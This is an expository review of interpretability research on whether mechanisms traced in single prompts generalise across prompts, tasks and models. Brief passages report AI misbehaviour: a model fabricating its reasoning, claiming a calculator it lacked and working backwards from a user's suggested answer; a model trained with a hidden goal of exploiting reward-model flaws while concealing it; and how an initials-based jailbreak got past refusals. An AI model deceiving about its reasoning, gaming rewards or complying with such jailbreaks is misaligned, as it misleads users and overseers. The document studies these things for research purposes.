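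The researchers then looked for the mechanism in a mistake they had not induced. They asked the model for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and it named a famous one that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When they asked about Josh Batson, one of the paper's authors, the model said it could not confidently name a paper, and the "known answer" features were inactive. The two prompts together support the explanation that the model recognised Karpathy's name and treated that as knowing the answer.

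One natural error shows that an invented answer can arise in this way, but invented answers could also have other causes, such as a false association learned in training. A study could estimate how often this mechanism is the cause by collecting a random sample of wrong answers, checking whether the "known answer" features were active on each, and suppressing those features to see whether the model then declined to answer.

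There is broader evidence for the features than for the explanation of the error. Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown entities, and had steered them to make a model refuse or hallucinate. Lindsey and colleagues say their work adds an account of the mechanism that computes such features and acts on them.

One sentence in their account goes far beyond its evidence. They write that the "can't answer" group is active by default "for any Human/Assistant prompt", because features for the dialogue format feed it. This is a prevalence claim that covers 100% of such prompts, except those on which something suppresses the group. In the same paper, they tested a very similar claim about another model by counting, as described below.

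### Refusals, a jailbreak and a diagnosis

The researchers also tested more than one prompt when they studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses harmful requests. They first traced a request for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which give off a toxic gas when mixed. They then generated graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from a public benchmark and ranked the features by average influence. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. This supports a general claim about refusals, at least for requests like those in the benchmark, although the paper doesn't give the share of refusals that each feature influenced.

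By contrast, the researchers warn that jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do what it would normally refuse, are diverse and that the mechanisms of one may not apply to others. The one they traced spelled a dangerous word through the initials of other words. The model began to comply because it assembled the letters without representing the word as a whole. When the researchers swapped one of the words for another with the same initial, the model became much readier to refuse partway through its reply.

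The researchers are equally careful about a medical example. Given a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain, the model suggested asking about visual disturbances, and its internal activity included features for preeclampsia, which the prompt did not name. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about appetite instead, which fits another diagnosis it had represented. They briefly describe three more cases. In one, about a man with swollen ankles, they could not tell from the graph whether the model was weighing the two likely diagnoses against each other. They call the main example a "single, brief case study" and say that it doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert.

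### Written reasoning that does not match the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and this chain of thought may misrepresent how they reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced one example in which the written reasoning matched the model's computation and two in which it did not. In the matching example, their graph shows that the model found the square root of 0.64 from the square root of 64, as it wrote. In one of the others, the model needed the cosine of 23,423, claimed to have used a calculator it didn't have, and apparently guessed.

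The third example used the same cosine, but the user suggested that the final answer was 4. Because the next step would be to multiply the cosine by 5, the model divided 4 by 5 and reported 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for the "4", or those for dividing by 5, moved the model away from 0.8.

The researchers also varied the suggested answer. On the cosine prompt, the model's reasoning consistently ended at the answer the user suggested, while on the square-root prompt it always ended at the correct one. The contrast therefore didn't depend on the number 4, but these checks still cover only two problems, which the researchers chose with a clear guess about what they would find. They describe the example as somewhat artificial and leave reliably detecting such cases "in the wild" for future work.

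In the addition example, too, the model's explanation doesn't match the graph. Claude 3.5 Haiku described adding 36 and 59 by the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. Here the model gave its explanation after the answer, so the explanation could not have guided the calculation.

Behavioural studies can measure how often reasoning is unfaithful because they don't need an attribution graph and can run on thousands of prompts. In one design, researchers change something in the prompt, such as a hint, and look for cases where the answer changes but the written reasoning never mentions the hint. In another, they edit the reasoning and check whether the answer changes. The resulting rates would not identify the mechanism behind the mismatch. A high rate of unmentioned hints, for example, would not show that the model works backwards from a suggested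 answer, as it did in the cosine case.

Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-it to reason step by step and checked whether the correct answer was already the top word somewhere in its internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. This was true in 89–92% of cases for questions that require retrieving a fact, and in 39–63% for questions that need several steps. For the multi-step questions, wrong answers chosen as controls were the top word in at most 5% of cases. Ordering puzzles were an exception, because the model worked them out only as it wrote its final steps.

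When the answer is present early, the reasoning could be a justification after the fact, but it isn't necessarily one. The model might compute the answer again while writing, and the study's own result on the Dallas prompt shows that a readable word may have no effect. Because types of question differ so much, a single rate of unfaithful reasoning for a model would depend mostly on the mix of questions.

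### A feature counted on 100 dialogues

In the last example, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a hidden goal, which was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The model learned about these flaws from invented documents. According to one of them, reward models favour poems with an extra verse about the poem itself. The model also learned not to admit what it was doing.

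Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represents these flaws. In ordinary text, it was active almost only in passages about the invented research. They then presented 100 short questions and statements as dialogues, and the feature was active on all 100. Without the dialogue format, it was active on only one of them, a request for a poem about a rainy day in Paris. A trace of one odd response, such as a poem with an extra verse, would have supported only the claim that the feature contributes to such responses when it is relevant to the subject.

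The count changed the claim about the feature, which is active whenever the model is in the role of the assistant, whatever the subject. The formula that gave a lower bound of 5% for one random success gives 97% for 100 successes out of 100, provided that the texts are a random sample of the population. Here the population is short single messages, so the result may not hold for long conversations. The feature was active on only 1 in 100 texts without the dialogue format, which matters just as much because it shows that the feature isn't simply active on all text.

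Five related features, which the researchers found harder to interpret, varied more. They were active in 100%, 19%, 68%, 92% and 100% of the dialogues, and in at most 3% of the controls. If the researchers had tested the first two features on only one dialogue each, they could have reported both as "active in dialogues", although the first was active in about five times as many dialogues as the second.

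How much the features affect the model's answers is a separate matter, and here the evidence returns to single examples:

- On a request for a one-line poem, the model added a verse about the poem in about 85% of samples. Suppressing the features cut the probability of the extra verse from about 48% to 12% at the point where the researchers measured it.
- On a question about law schools, it told the user to call the emergency services in 42% of 50 samples and to vote in 56%. With the features suppressed, these fell to 6% and 0%.
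- On a question about soup, it recommended chocolate, mostly through a separate habit that training had instilled. The features contributed only weakly, though suppressing them strongly was enough to change the answer to vegetables.

The feature is active in nearly all short dialogues, and the group it belongs to has a large effect on some responses and a small one on others. The researchers did not measure the share of responses that the group changes. The result also comes from one specially trained model, so it is not evidence of how often ordinary models have hidden goals.

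The table sets out what each example supports once the later evidence is included.

| Example | Evidence beyond the traced prompt | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step recall | Swaps between 50 states in Gemma-2-2B; edits to the state or country in Gemma-3-4B-it | Existence in several models; near-universal influence of the state or country on questions that Gemma-3-4B-it answers correctly |
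| Addition | Feature activity on all 10,000 sums; one feature tested in a citation | When each feature is active; existence of the mechanism and of its reuse elsewhere |
| Opposites in three languages | Feature overlap on translated paragraphs, compared with unrelated ones | Widespread shared activity in the middle layers; existence of a shared mechanism for opposites |
| Known and unknown names | A few names, one natural error, and earlier work on similar features | Existence of the mechanism, and of one error it explains |
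| Refusals | Graphs for 200 harmful prompts | A common set of influential features, with no stated share |
| Medical diagnosis | Three further cases in less detail | Existence |
| Unfaithful reasoning | Different hints on the same problems | Existence of working backwards from a hint |
| Hidden goal | 100 dialogues and 100 controls | Prevalence of the feature's activity in short dialogues; existence of its effect on responses |

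## Does a model use one mechanism for every prompt of a task?

For most of the well-known examples, nobody has counted how often the mechanism occurs in a stated set of prompts, so a reader who generalises from the traced prompt has to assume that the model handles similar prompts the same way. Researchers who look for the circuit behind a whole task make the same assumption, because they combine many prompts into one result. Several groups tested it in 2026, mostly on small open models. They disagree about what the results mean, largely because they disagree about when two computations count as the same mechanism.

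### How researchers find a circuit for a task

The usual method treats the model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and whose edges carry the output of one component to a later one. The researcher collects prompts that represent a task. A common task is indirect object identification, in which the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". The researcher pairs each prompt with a counterfactual version, altered so that a different answer is correct.

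The researcher then scores every edge. To do this exactly, they replace the activity that the edge carries with its activity on the partner prompt and record how much the output changes. Faster methods estimate this effect for all edges at once. The researcher averages each edge's score over the $n$ prompts,

$$s(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s(e; x_i)$$

and keeps the edges with the highest averages as the circuit.

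To check the circuit, the researcher runs the model with every other edge replaced in the same way and measures faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. If $m$ is the margin by which the output favours the correct answer over the counterfactual one, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose the margin is 4 for the full model, −2 with everything replaced and 2.8 for the circuit. Faithfulness is then 4.8 divided by 6, or 0.8, a common target. The score can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

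Researchers usually compare two circuits by calculating their Jaccard overlap, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Lindsey and colleagues calculated this overlap for features in two languages.

No step in this procedure checks whether the model handles all the prompts alike. The averaging produces a single circuit in any case.

### A faithful circuit can mix two mechanisms

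Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks to show what can go wrong. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what a given box contains. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit found on addition scored −0.17 on entity binding, and a circuit found on entity binding scored 0.12 on addition, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently.

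They then ran the method on an equal mixture of addition and entity-binding prompts. The resulting circuit scored 0.92 on addition, as high as the circuit found on addition alone, and 0.70 on entity binding, where the dedicated circuit scored 0.60. Of its edges, 28% were in both dedicated circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task could have described this faithful circuit as its mechanism. High faithfulness over many prompts is therefore no evidence that the model uses one mechanism on all of them.

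### When a circuit from one variant meets another

Rai and colleagues next looked for the same problem inside single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the complexity, the syntax or the subject matter while keeping the task the same. For example, one variant of the "Mary and John" task had three people instead of two. For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit and another 200 to test it. In GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they then tested whether the circuit from one variant also explained the model's behaviour on another. They counted a failure when the other variant's circuit did worse than the variant's own circuit by more than sampling noise would explain.

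| Task | Pairs of variants | Each circuit explains the other variant | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits carried over in both directions in 32% of the pairs. That figure depends heavily on which variants the researchers wrote, because about three quarters of the pairs came from entity binding. In sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated string of tokens, every circuit carried over. In the indirect-object task, circuits carried over both ways in only one pair in seven.

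The seven pairs in which neither circuit explained the other variant are the strongest evidence for different mechanisms. The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret, because one mechanism might contain the other or the two might partly overlap. Some of these failures may also be small, since they only had to exceed the noise to be counted.

Rai and colleagues found a large difference in Qwen2.5-7B when they varied which item in the list the question asked about. The circuit for questions about the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Anyone who traced a single prompt about the first item and generalized to the whole list would probably have been wrong about the items near the end.

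Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by their edge scores before looking for circuits. In the seven clearest cases, this largely separated the two variants without using labels for them. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently better separated than those from a random split of the prompts. So the method can find sharp differences between prompts, but a researcher could not rely on it to find all the mechanisms in a task.

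### Rewording the prompt

Changing only the wording of the prompts can also change the circuit. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish this from a simpler problem, which is that the method can find a different circuit when given a new sample of prompts from the same source. They reduced the sampling problem with a better way of scoring edges. The older method treats the activity on an edge as changing at a constant rate between the counterfactual prompt and the original, while theirs follows the actual change.

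A model can use different circuits for different templates of the same task. One study took 1,000 prompts for one task, written in several templates, and found a circuit for each prompt separately. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the model has to choose a singular or plural verb, the templates formed two groups, with substantial circuit overlap within each group and almost none between them. Noise in the method could not easily produce this pattern, because it would also reduce the overlap within groups. The study reports that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M also used different circuits for different templates on the indirect-object task and on a task that asks for a later year.

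Since people can phrase a task in countless ways, Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable. They give a single example of how the lack of a common circuit matters in practice. When they took a circuit for encouraging plural verbs from one prompt and applied it to another, the model favoured singular verbs instead.

Their results are also a reason not to judge a circuit by its faithfulness on one prompt. For one agreement prompt, a circuit of 31 edges missed perfect faithfulness by 0.267. When they allowed a larger circuit, the error rose to about 80, although adding edges should reduce it. Such extreme values usually occur when the full model's preference is nearly the same on the original prompt and its partner, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero and magnifies a small mismatch.

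### One circuit for each prompt

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, explain why the circuit can depend on the wording. They trace each prompt separately, without a replacement model, working backwards from the components that contribute directly to the answer. To find out why an attention head attended to a particular word, they remove the most important contributions from earlier components, one at a time, until the head's attention to that word falls below a threshold. They call the removed contributions signals. The method explains why heads attend where they do, which attribution graphs leave out by freezing attention, but it doesn't explain what led the MLP layers to produce their signals.

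They used the indirect-object task with two orders of names and 15 surface wordings, and kept the prompts that the model answered correctly. They grouped the circuits by Jaccard overlap, counting a signal as shared only if it came from the same component and travelled along the same direction in the model's activity. GPT-2 small's circuits split cleanly by the order of the names, while Pythia-160M's fell into many small groups that followed the wording. A researcher who worked out which rewordings were safe to ignore in one model would therefore be wrong about the other.

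In GPT-2 small, the mechanisms for the two name orders differ largely in the input to one attention head, head 9 in layer 9. This head copies the correct name to the output whether that name comes first or second in the pair. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer comes second. Four other heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a parallel pair, and head 9 uses that mark. In "While Justin and Daniel were working at the house, Daniel gave a snack to", the answer comes first, so the mark would point to the wrong person. Here head 9 receives more general cues about repeated and parallel structure.

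A language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive. By their statistical test, the descriptions fitted better than chance for 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small and 31% in Gemma-2-2B. Franco and colleagues also compared the signals numerically, so the evidence that the signals differ doesn't depend on the descriptions.

They also gave mGPT, a multilingual model, the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. Similarly, the model reused components across the languages, but many signals were specific to one language. Circuits grouped first by the order of names and then by language, and related languages had more similar circuits. The distance between circuits had a correlation of 0.88 with the genetic distance between languages, but this is based on only six pairs of languages.

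### Many circuits, one mechanism?

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, argue that researchers often mistake differences between circuits for differences between mechanisms. They kept the task fixed, copying a token from an earlier repetition in a random string, and changed only how common the tokens were. They used tokens from four frequency bands, plus a control sample that followed natural frequencies, and repeated the whole procedure three times on each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

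Circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 0.37 to 0.76 on average, depending on the model, only slightly less than the 0.39 to 0.79 for repeated extractions within one band. The incomplete overlap between bands is therefore weak evidence of specialisation, although circuits for rarer words were larger in all models but the smallest. In the largest model, Pythia-1.4b, only 21–27% of edges appeared in all three extractions from the same band. Even so, a circuit from one extraction did as well on another extraction's prompts as on its own, to within about 2% on average.

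If edges found only for rare words performed a computation that only rare words need, adding them should help mainly on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues added the edges specific to each frequency band to the core edges shared by all conditions. Each set's gain on the other bands was 81–97% of its gain on its own band. They conclude that the method picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges, because the model has several redundant routes for the same information.

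To check that their tests could find a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules, copying an answer from the prompt or recalling a memorised one. They confirmed that six of these models used different components for each rule, and the tests detected the difference in all six. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement was consistent with the main result.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' conclusion also depends on how they tested a circuit. They kept only the selected edges, whereas many researchers keep every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, including those the method did not select. For the core common to all five conditions in Pythia-1.4b, keeping every outgoing edge raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. Under that looser test, even a badly incomplete circuit looks nearly faithful, and a researcher would not notice that several different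 sets of edges can do the same job.

This is a good objection to evidence that relies on overlap alone, as much of the evidence from Wu and colleagues does. Even the results of Rai and colleagues suggest that overlap is a poor guide to function. Their median overlap was 0.54 for pairs of circuits that carried over in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that carried over in only one, and not much lower, at 0.45, for the seven pairs that carried over in neither.

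This objection is weaker against the main finding of Rai and colleagues, because they ran each circuit on the other variant's prompts, the kind of test that Bayat Makou and colleagues ask for. The two studies also varied different things. Replacing common words with rare ones in a copying task doesn't require a different method, but asking about the eighth item of a list instead of the first might. Both results can be right. In the study by Rai and colleagues, sequence completion, the task closest to copying, was the one on which all the circuits carried over.

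Bayat Makou and colleagues did not test whether the model specialises by token position or by features inside a component. Attribution graphs describe the computation at those levels, so the study's result does not show that two different graphs describe the same mechanism.

### The figure depends on what has to match

Interpretations of the indirect-object study depend on what counts as one mechanism. Rai and colleagues cite it as evidence that GPT-2 small uses several mechanisms for one task. Bayat Makou and colleagues emphasise that the same head keeps its role while its input changes, and they compare this to their own finding. They also note that Franco and colleagues didn't test whether a circuit for one order of names works on the other.

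Suppose a researcher has traced the sentence about Jack and Kelly and wants to make a prevalence claim. If the mechanism is "head 9 in layer 9 copies the right name", the model might use it on nearly every prompt of this type. If the mechanism is "the model picks out the second item of a pair", it can apply only when the answer comes second, so the model can use it on at most half the prompts in a set balanced between the two orders.

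Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured the effect of the definition while keeping the prompts, models and method the same. For six tasks in five models, they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, made up of the top-scoring 10% of units. They then measured what share of a prompt's circuit consists of units that appear in at least half of the circuits for that task.

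The median was 88.6% when the units were attention heads and whole MLP blocks, and 3.9% when they were individual neurons. Depending on the choice of unit, a researcher could therefore report that the model uses almost the same circuit on every prompt, or that it almost never does, from the same model and prompts. Counting only components that appear in all 1,000 circuits lowered the average for whole components to 38.5%.

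Using the coarse definition to generalise from one prompt has a serious weakness, because a definition loose enough to group all of a task's prompts can also group different tasks, such as addition and science questions. Li and Subramani found that removing a task's circuit of whole components reduced accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of what recurs across prompts may therefore be general machinery that the model needs for any text. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 components common to all six tasks were MLP blocks.

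Neuron circuits, by contrast, were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred across a task's prompts. Removing a task's own neurons lowered performance on that task by 29.4 points more than removing another task's neurons. Feature circuits in Gemma-2-2B behaved similarly and were only slightly more consistent across prompts. This fits the twelve "during" prompts, which shared no active feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers can instead group features by role, but how often a mechanism appears then depends on how they define the groups.

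The choice of method adds another uncertainty. Li and Subramani scored units on the same tasks with a second method, and the circuits from the two methods overlapped by only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56, when both were found with the same method.

One way to choose a level of description is to ask what a component does as well as whether it appears. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared prompts that describe a task in words with prompts that only give examples of it. Some attention heads were active for both styles and had the same output. In both styles, one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promoted words related to cities when the task was to name a country's capital, and words related to companies when the task was to name a product's maker. This is better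 evidence of a common mechanism than the head's presence alone, since a head can do different things in different tasks. But the comparison covered only heads that were consistently active on prompts the model answered correctly, so it can't show what happens on prompts the model answered incorrectly.

The table lists the main results. They come from different models and tasks, so only the two rows from Li and Subramani are directly comparable.

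| What has to match | Result | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | Units present in at least half of the circuits make up 88.6% of a typical prompt's circuit | Li and Subramani |
| Neurons | The same measure gives 3.9% | Li and Subramani |
| Edges | 21–27% recur in three extractions from one word-frequency band, in Pythia-1.4b | Bayat Makou and colleagues |
| Signals reaching the head that copies the name | Different for the two orders of names, in GPT-2 small | Franco and colleagues |
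| A circuit's performance on another variant | Good in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs | Rai and colleagues |
| Performance of the edges common to at least three of five conditions | At least 99% of the full circuit's, in models above 70 million parameters | Bayat Makou and colleagues |

The last row shows that such a figure can depend heavily on how many conditions an edge must appear in. When Bayat Makou and colleagues keep only the edges found in all five conditions, the core retains 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4b, compared with at least 99% for edges found in any three.

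Wu and colleagues propose to avoid the problem by defining a task as the set of prompts that engage the same circuit. This would make circuits easier to apply, because a researcher would know which prompts an intervention should affect. But the model would then use the circuit on 100% of the task's prompts by definition, so a claim about the circuit's prevalence within the task would be uninformative. It would be more useful to measure what share of an independently chosen set of prompts, such as a week of users' questions, belongs to the task.

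### From one model to another

A mechanism that one model uses for every prompt may be absent from another model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compared the attention heads that matter most for the indirect-object task in several models. In GPT-2 small and OLMoE 1B-7B, these heads copy a name to the output. In Pythia 1B, they attend to the previous token, and in OLMo 1B, they keep attention away from the repeated name. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B both choose the right name nearly always, so models can do the task equally well with different mechanisms. The paper recommends working out the circuit again for each new model.

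Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when researchers can expect a finding about one model to hold in another. He compares the problem to studying human beings through a sample of people. A model is one case, defined by its architecture, starting parameters and training data, and researchers rarely say which population of models it is supposed to represent or what would count as the same circuit in another model. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the first head in layer 3 to do the same job in two models.

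Trott suggests five respects in which mechanisms in two models might correspond:

- **Function:** some component in each model does the same job, wherever it is.
- **Development:** the component appears at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** it sits at a similar depth in the network.
- **Relation:** it interacts with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** it corresponds to a similar geometric structure in the model's weights or activity.

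He tested development and position on a very simple mechanism, heads that attend to the immediately preceding token. For a text of $n$ tokens, he scored each head by the average attention it pays from each token to the one before,

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1)$$

where $A_h(i,j)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $j$. He used Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine versions of each that differed only in their random starting point, and measured them at 16 stages of training on ten English stories.

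These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. They appeared earlier and became stronger in larger models, and a single curve for all the models explained 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score. Their position in the network was much less consistent than their development, even between versions of the same model.

This is a favourable case because Trott chose a mechanism that is simple and useful for predicting almost any text, and his models share a design and training data. He measured where the heads attend, which does not fully establish what they do. He expects findings to carry over best when a mechanism is closely tied to tokens and doesn't depend on a concept that people have brought to the model. Attending to the previous token fits that description better than looking up a US state before its capital, and probably better than planning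 a rhyme, on which open models differ.

Trott mentions in a footnote that the prompt could be added to the definition of a case, which would make the right population even harder to identify. His list is still useful within one model. The head that copies the name in GPT-2 small has the same function and position for both orders of names, and only its relation to earlier components changes. Features for the intermediate state in Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemma-2-2B correspond in function, but that gives little reason to expect the state to appear at the same depth in a third model, or to determine the answer equally often there.

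## How do authors word their conclusions?

How often a mechanism occurs depends on the prompts, the model and the definition of the mechanism, so a conclusion that leaves one of these out is ambiguous. Lindsey and colleagues specify all three in some sentences and none in others, sometimes only a few paragraphs apart. They also explain what they intend their examples to prove, so readers can compare individual sentences with that standard.

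### The "existence proofs" passage

In a note on approach and limitations, after the introduction's summary of results, Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs about mechanisms "within a particular model". They suspect that similar mechanisms are at work beyond these examples but say they cannot guarantee it, so their claim about other prompts is a conjecture.

Lindsey and colleagues' term "existence proof" is a little too strong. A mathematical existence proof leaves no doubt that the object exists, whereas they describe attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses, which interventions make more credible. Their own gloss, "concrete evidence", is more accurate. They also write that the mechanisms operate in "certain contexts", which could mean single prompts or whole types of situation, such as any question about a state capital. A trace of one prompt supports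 only the narrower meaning.

### Bounded, counted and generic sentences

A bounded claim names the example it is about. A counted claim gives a share of some set of cases. A generic statement is about a kind of thing and states no quantity, as in "language models plan ahead". The paper by Lindsey and colleagues contains all three, and the table compares the evidence needed to support some of its sentences with the evidence it reports.

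| Wording | Kind | Evidence it calls for | Evidence reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in this example, the model performs genuine two-step reasoning internally" | Bounded | A trace of the Dallas prompt that holds in the original model | A graph and interventions |
| "a striking instance of Claude forming internally generated plans" | Bounded | The same for the "rabbit" couplet | A graph and interventions |
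| The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases | Counted | A stated sample and a rule for success | 25 randomly sampled poems and two injected words |
| Features for planned words in "about half of the poems we investigated" | Counted, without a total | The number of poems and how the researchers chose them | Neither |
| "almost every prompt we investigate" shows several pathways | Counted, without a number | A list of prompts and a rule for telling pathways apart | The published graphs and an unstated number of others |
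| "the model is skeptical of user requests by default" | Generic, about one model | A sample of user requests, with the "can't answer" features measured on each | Traces of a few questions about named people |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" reasons in several steps | Generic, about one model | A set of questions that need several steps, and a count | Several case studies |
| Models "think ahead" | Generic, about models in general | Counts in a range of models | Two examples from one model |

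In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues conclude that models "think ahead" about their goals and choose what to do accordingly. They had just described two cases of Claude 3.5 Haiku working backwards from a goal, in the "rabbit" couplet and in a cosine problem with a suggested answer. The conclusion is hard to refute because it doesn't specify how many models plan or how often. Gemma-2-2B improvised the same couplet, but a defender could reply that nobody had claimed that all models plan, or that any model always does.

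Leaving out the prompt can even make two true findings look contradictory, because readers may take each one as a general claim about the model. When Lindsey and colleagues discuss the jailbreak in which Claude 3.5 Haiku assembles a dangerous word from initials, they write that "the model doesn't know what it plans to say until it actually says it". Out of context, this sounds like a claim that the model doesn't plan ahead. But the model could easily have a rhyme ready before it starts a line of verse and still put together an unfamiliar acronym letter by letter.

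### What "routinely" could mean

The introduction claims that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely uses multiple intermediate reasoning steps 'in its head'". A footnote explains that "in its head" means during the forward pass, the single run through the model's layers that produces the next token, rather than in reasoning the model writes out.

Most readers probably take "routinely" to mean that the model does this on most multi-step questions. That is a prevalence claim, and the paper has no count to support it.

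"Routinely" could also mean that the model reasons this way in many different situations, and the paper supports this reading better. Besides the state capitals example, the model represented preeclampsia as an intermediate step before suggesting a question for a patient. When asked for (4 + 5) × 3, it activated features for 4 + 5, which can lead it either to say "9" or to use the 9 in the multiplication, and it answered 27. These examples show that the behaviour occurs in several domains, but not how often it occurs in any of them. The wording "in several of the cases we traced" would have been accurate.

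The sentence is almost trivially true if a reasoning step is defined very broadly. Lindsey and colleagues observe that in most prompts, the paths through a graph start at features for the input's words, pass through more abstract features, and end at features that promote particular outputs. If every abstract feature on the way counts as a step, the model uses intermediate steps nearly all the time, even when it only completes a familiar phrase. A reader who has just seen the model go from Dallas to Texas to Austin will expect the sentence to mean something more specific.

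Later passages are more cautious than the introduction. In their review of related work, Lindsey and colleagues mention an earlier study which found that explicit two-step recall is not always present, and they call this consistent with their own results. They list as open questions how many steps a model can perform in one forward pass, whether that number depends on the type of question, and to what extent the mechanisms in their case studies are universal across models. So they presumably did not intend their remark that models think ahead as a finding about all models.

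### The case for a generous reading

Summary sentences have to be short, and Lindsey and colleagues had seen far more than they published. They say their general observations come from "studying many attribution graphs", and that language-independent features are central to their published examples "and others we have looked at". They report that a trained person can often spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours, so a team of 27 authors could have looked at hundreds of graphs. Since their method gives satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts, they must have traced several times as many prompts as they could interpret.

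On this reading, "routinely" is an expert's impression, formed without counting cases. Such impressions are evidence and may well be right. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that their method can underestimate how far a mechanism generalises, because different features may do the same job on different prompts.

Nobody outside the team can check an impression formed from unpublished graphs. The researchers chose the prompts, and readable graphs presumably shaped their impression more than unreadable ones did. The generous reading also fits claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku better than claims about models in general, because most of the graphs behind the paper come from that one model.

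Lindsey and colleagues qualify their claims in the note on approach and again in a section on limitations. A reader who stops after the summary of results, or quotes one sentence from it, will miss these qualifications.

### An audit of 186 claims

Other researchers have tried to count how often claims in this field sound stronger than their evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, ran a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the inner workings of models. They ranked both the claims and the methods on the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which has three rungs. They illustrate it with research on why models refuse requests:

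- **Association.** Researchers can predict from a layer's activity whether the model will refuse. This supports the claim that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it.
- **Intervention.** Changing the activity changes how often the model refuses. This supports a claim about the conditions tested, but not that researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect extends to new jailbreaks.
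- **Counterfactual.** On one particular prompt where a jailbreak worked, a certain change in the activity would have made the model refuse. This supports a claim about that prompt and no other.

Most papers don't say exactly what quantity they are estimating, so Joshi and colleagues ranked each claim by its wording. They marked a potential gap whenever the claim ranked higher than the method. For example, a claim that a component "encodes" a concept, or that researchers have found "the" circuit, can be counterfactual, while the experiment may have been an intervention, which ranks lower.

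They found such a gap in roughly half of the claims. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than unreliable findings, and acknowledge that researchers may use some of these verbs by convention, without intending the stronger meaning.

The figure of one half is uncertain, partly because the annotators were AI models. Depending on the annotator, the share of claims with a gap ranged from 34.4% (64 of 186) to 63.4% (118 of 186). Agreement between annotators ranged from 0.52 to 0.64 across types of paper, where 1 is perfect. The main annotator was less confident about claims with larger gaps, averaging 4.0 for a two-rung gap and 4.9 for no gap. But the annotators' agreement about confidence was close to chance, at 0.11, so Joshi and colleagues warn that this pattern may only reflect how one model rates its own certainty. Even perfect agreement between AI models would not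 show that human readers understand "encodes" in the stronger sense.

The sample is also small. The 50 papers contributed 3.7 claims each on average, and claims in the same paper reflect the same authors' wording habits. For a random sample with a true share of one half, the margin of error would be about 7 percentage points if all 186 claims were independent. If all the claims in each paper fell in the same category, it would be about 14. The result applies to the whole field only to the extent that the 50 papers represent it.

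The most serious objection concerns the top rung, counterfactual claims. Researchers can run a language model on the same prompt twice, once normally and once with some activity changed, which nobody can do with a patient who has already taken a drug. Someone who thinks this answers the counterfactual question would not count many of the gaps. Joshi and colleagues think a counterfactual claim must also specify what stays fixed, and they list as an open question when interventional and counterfactual evidence coincide.

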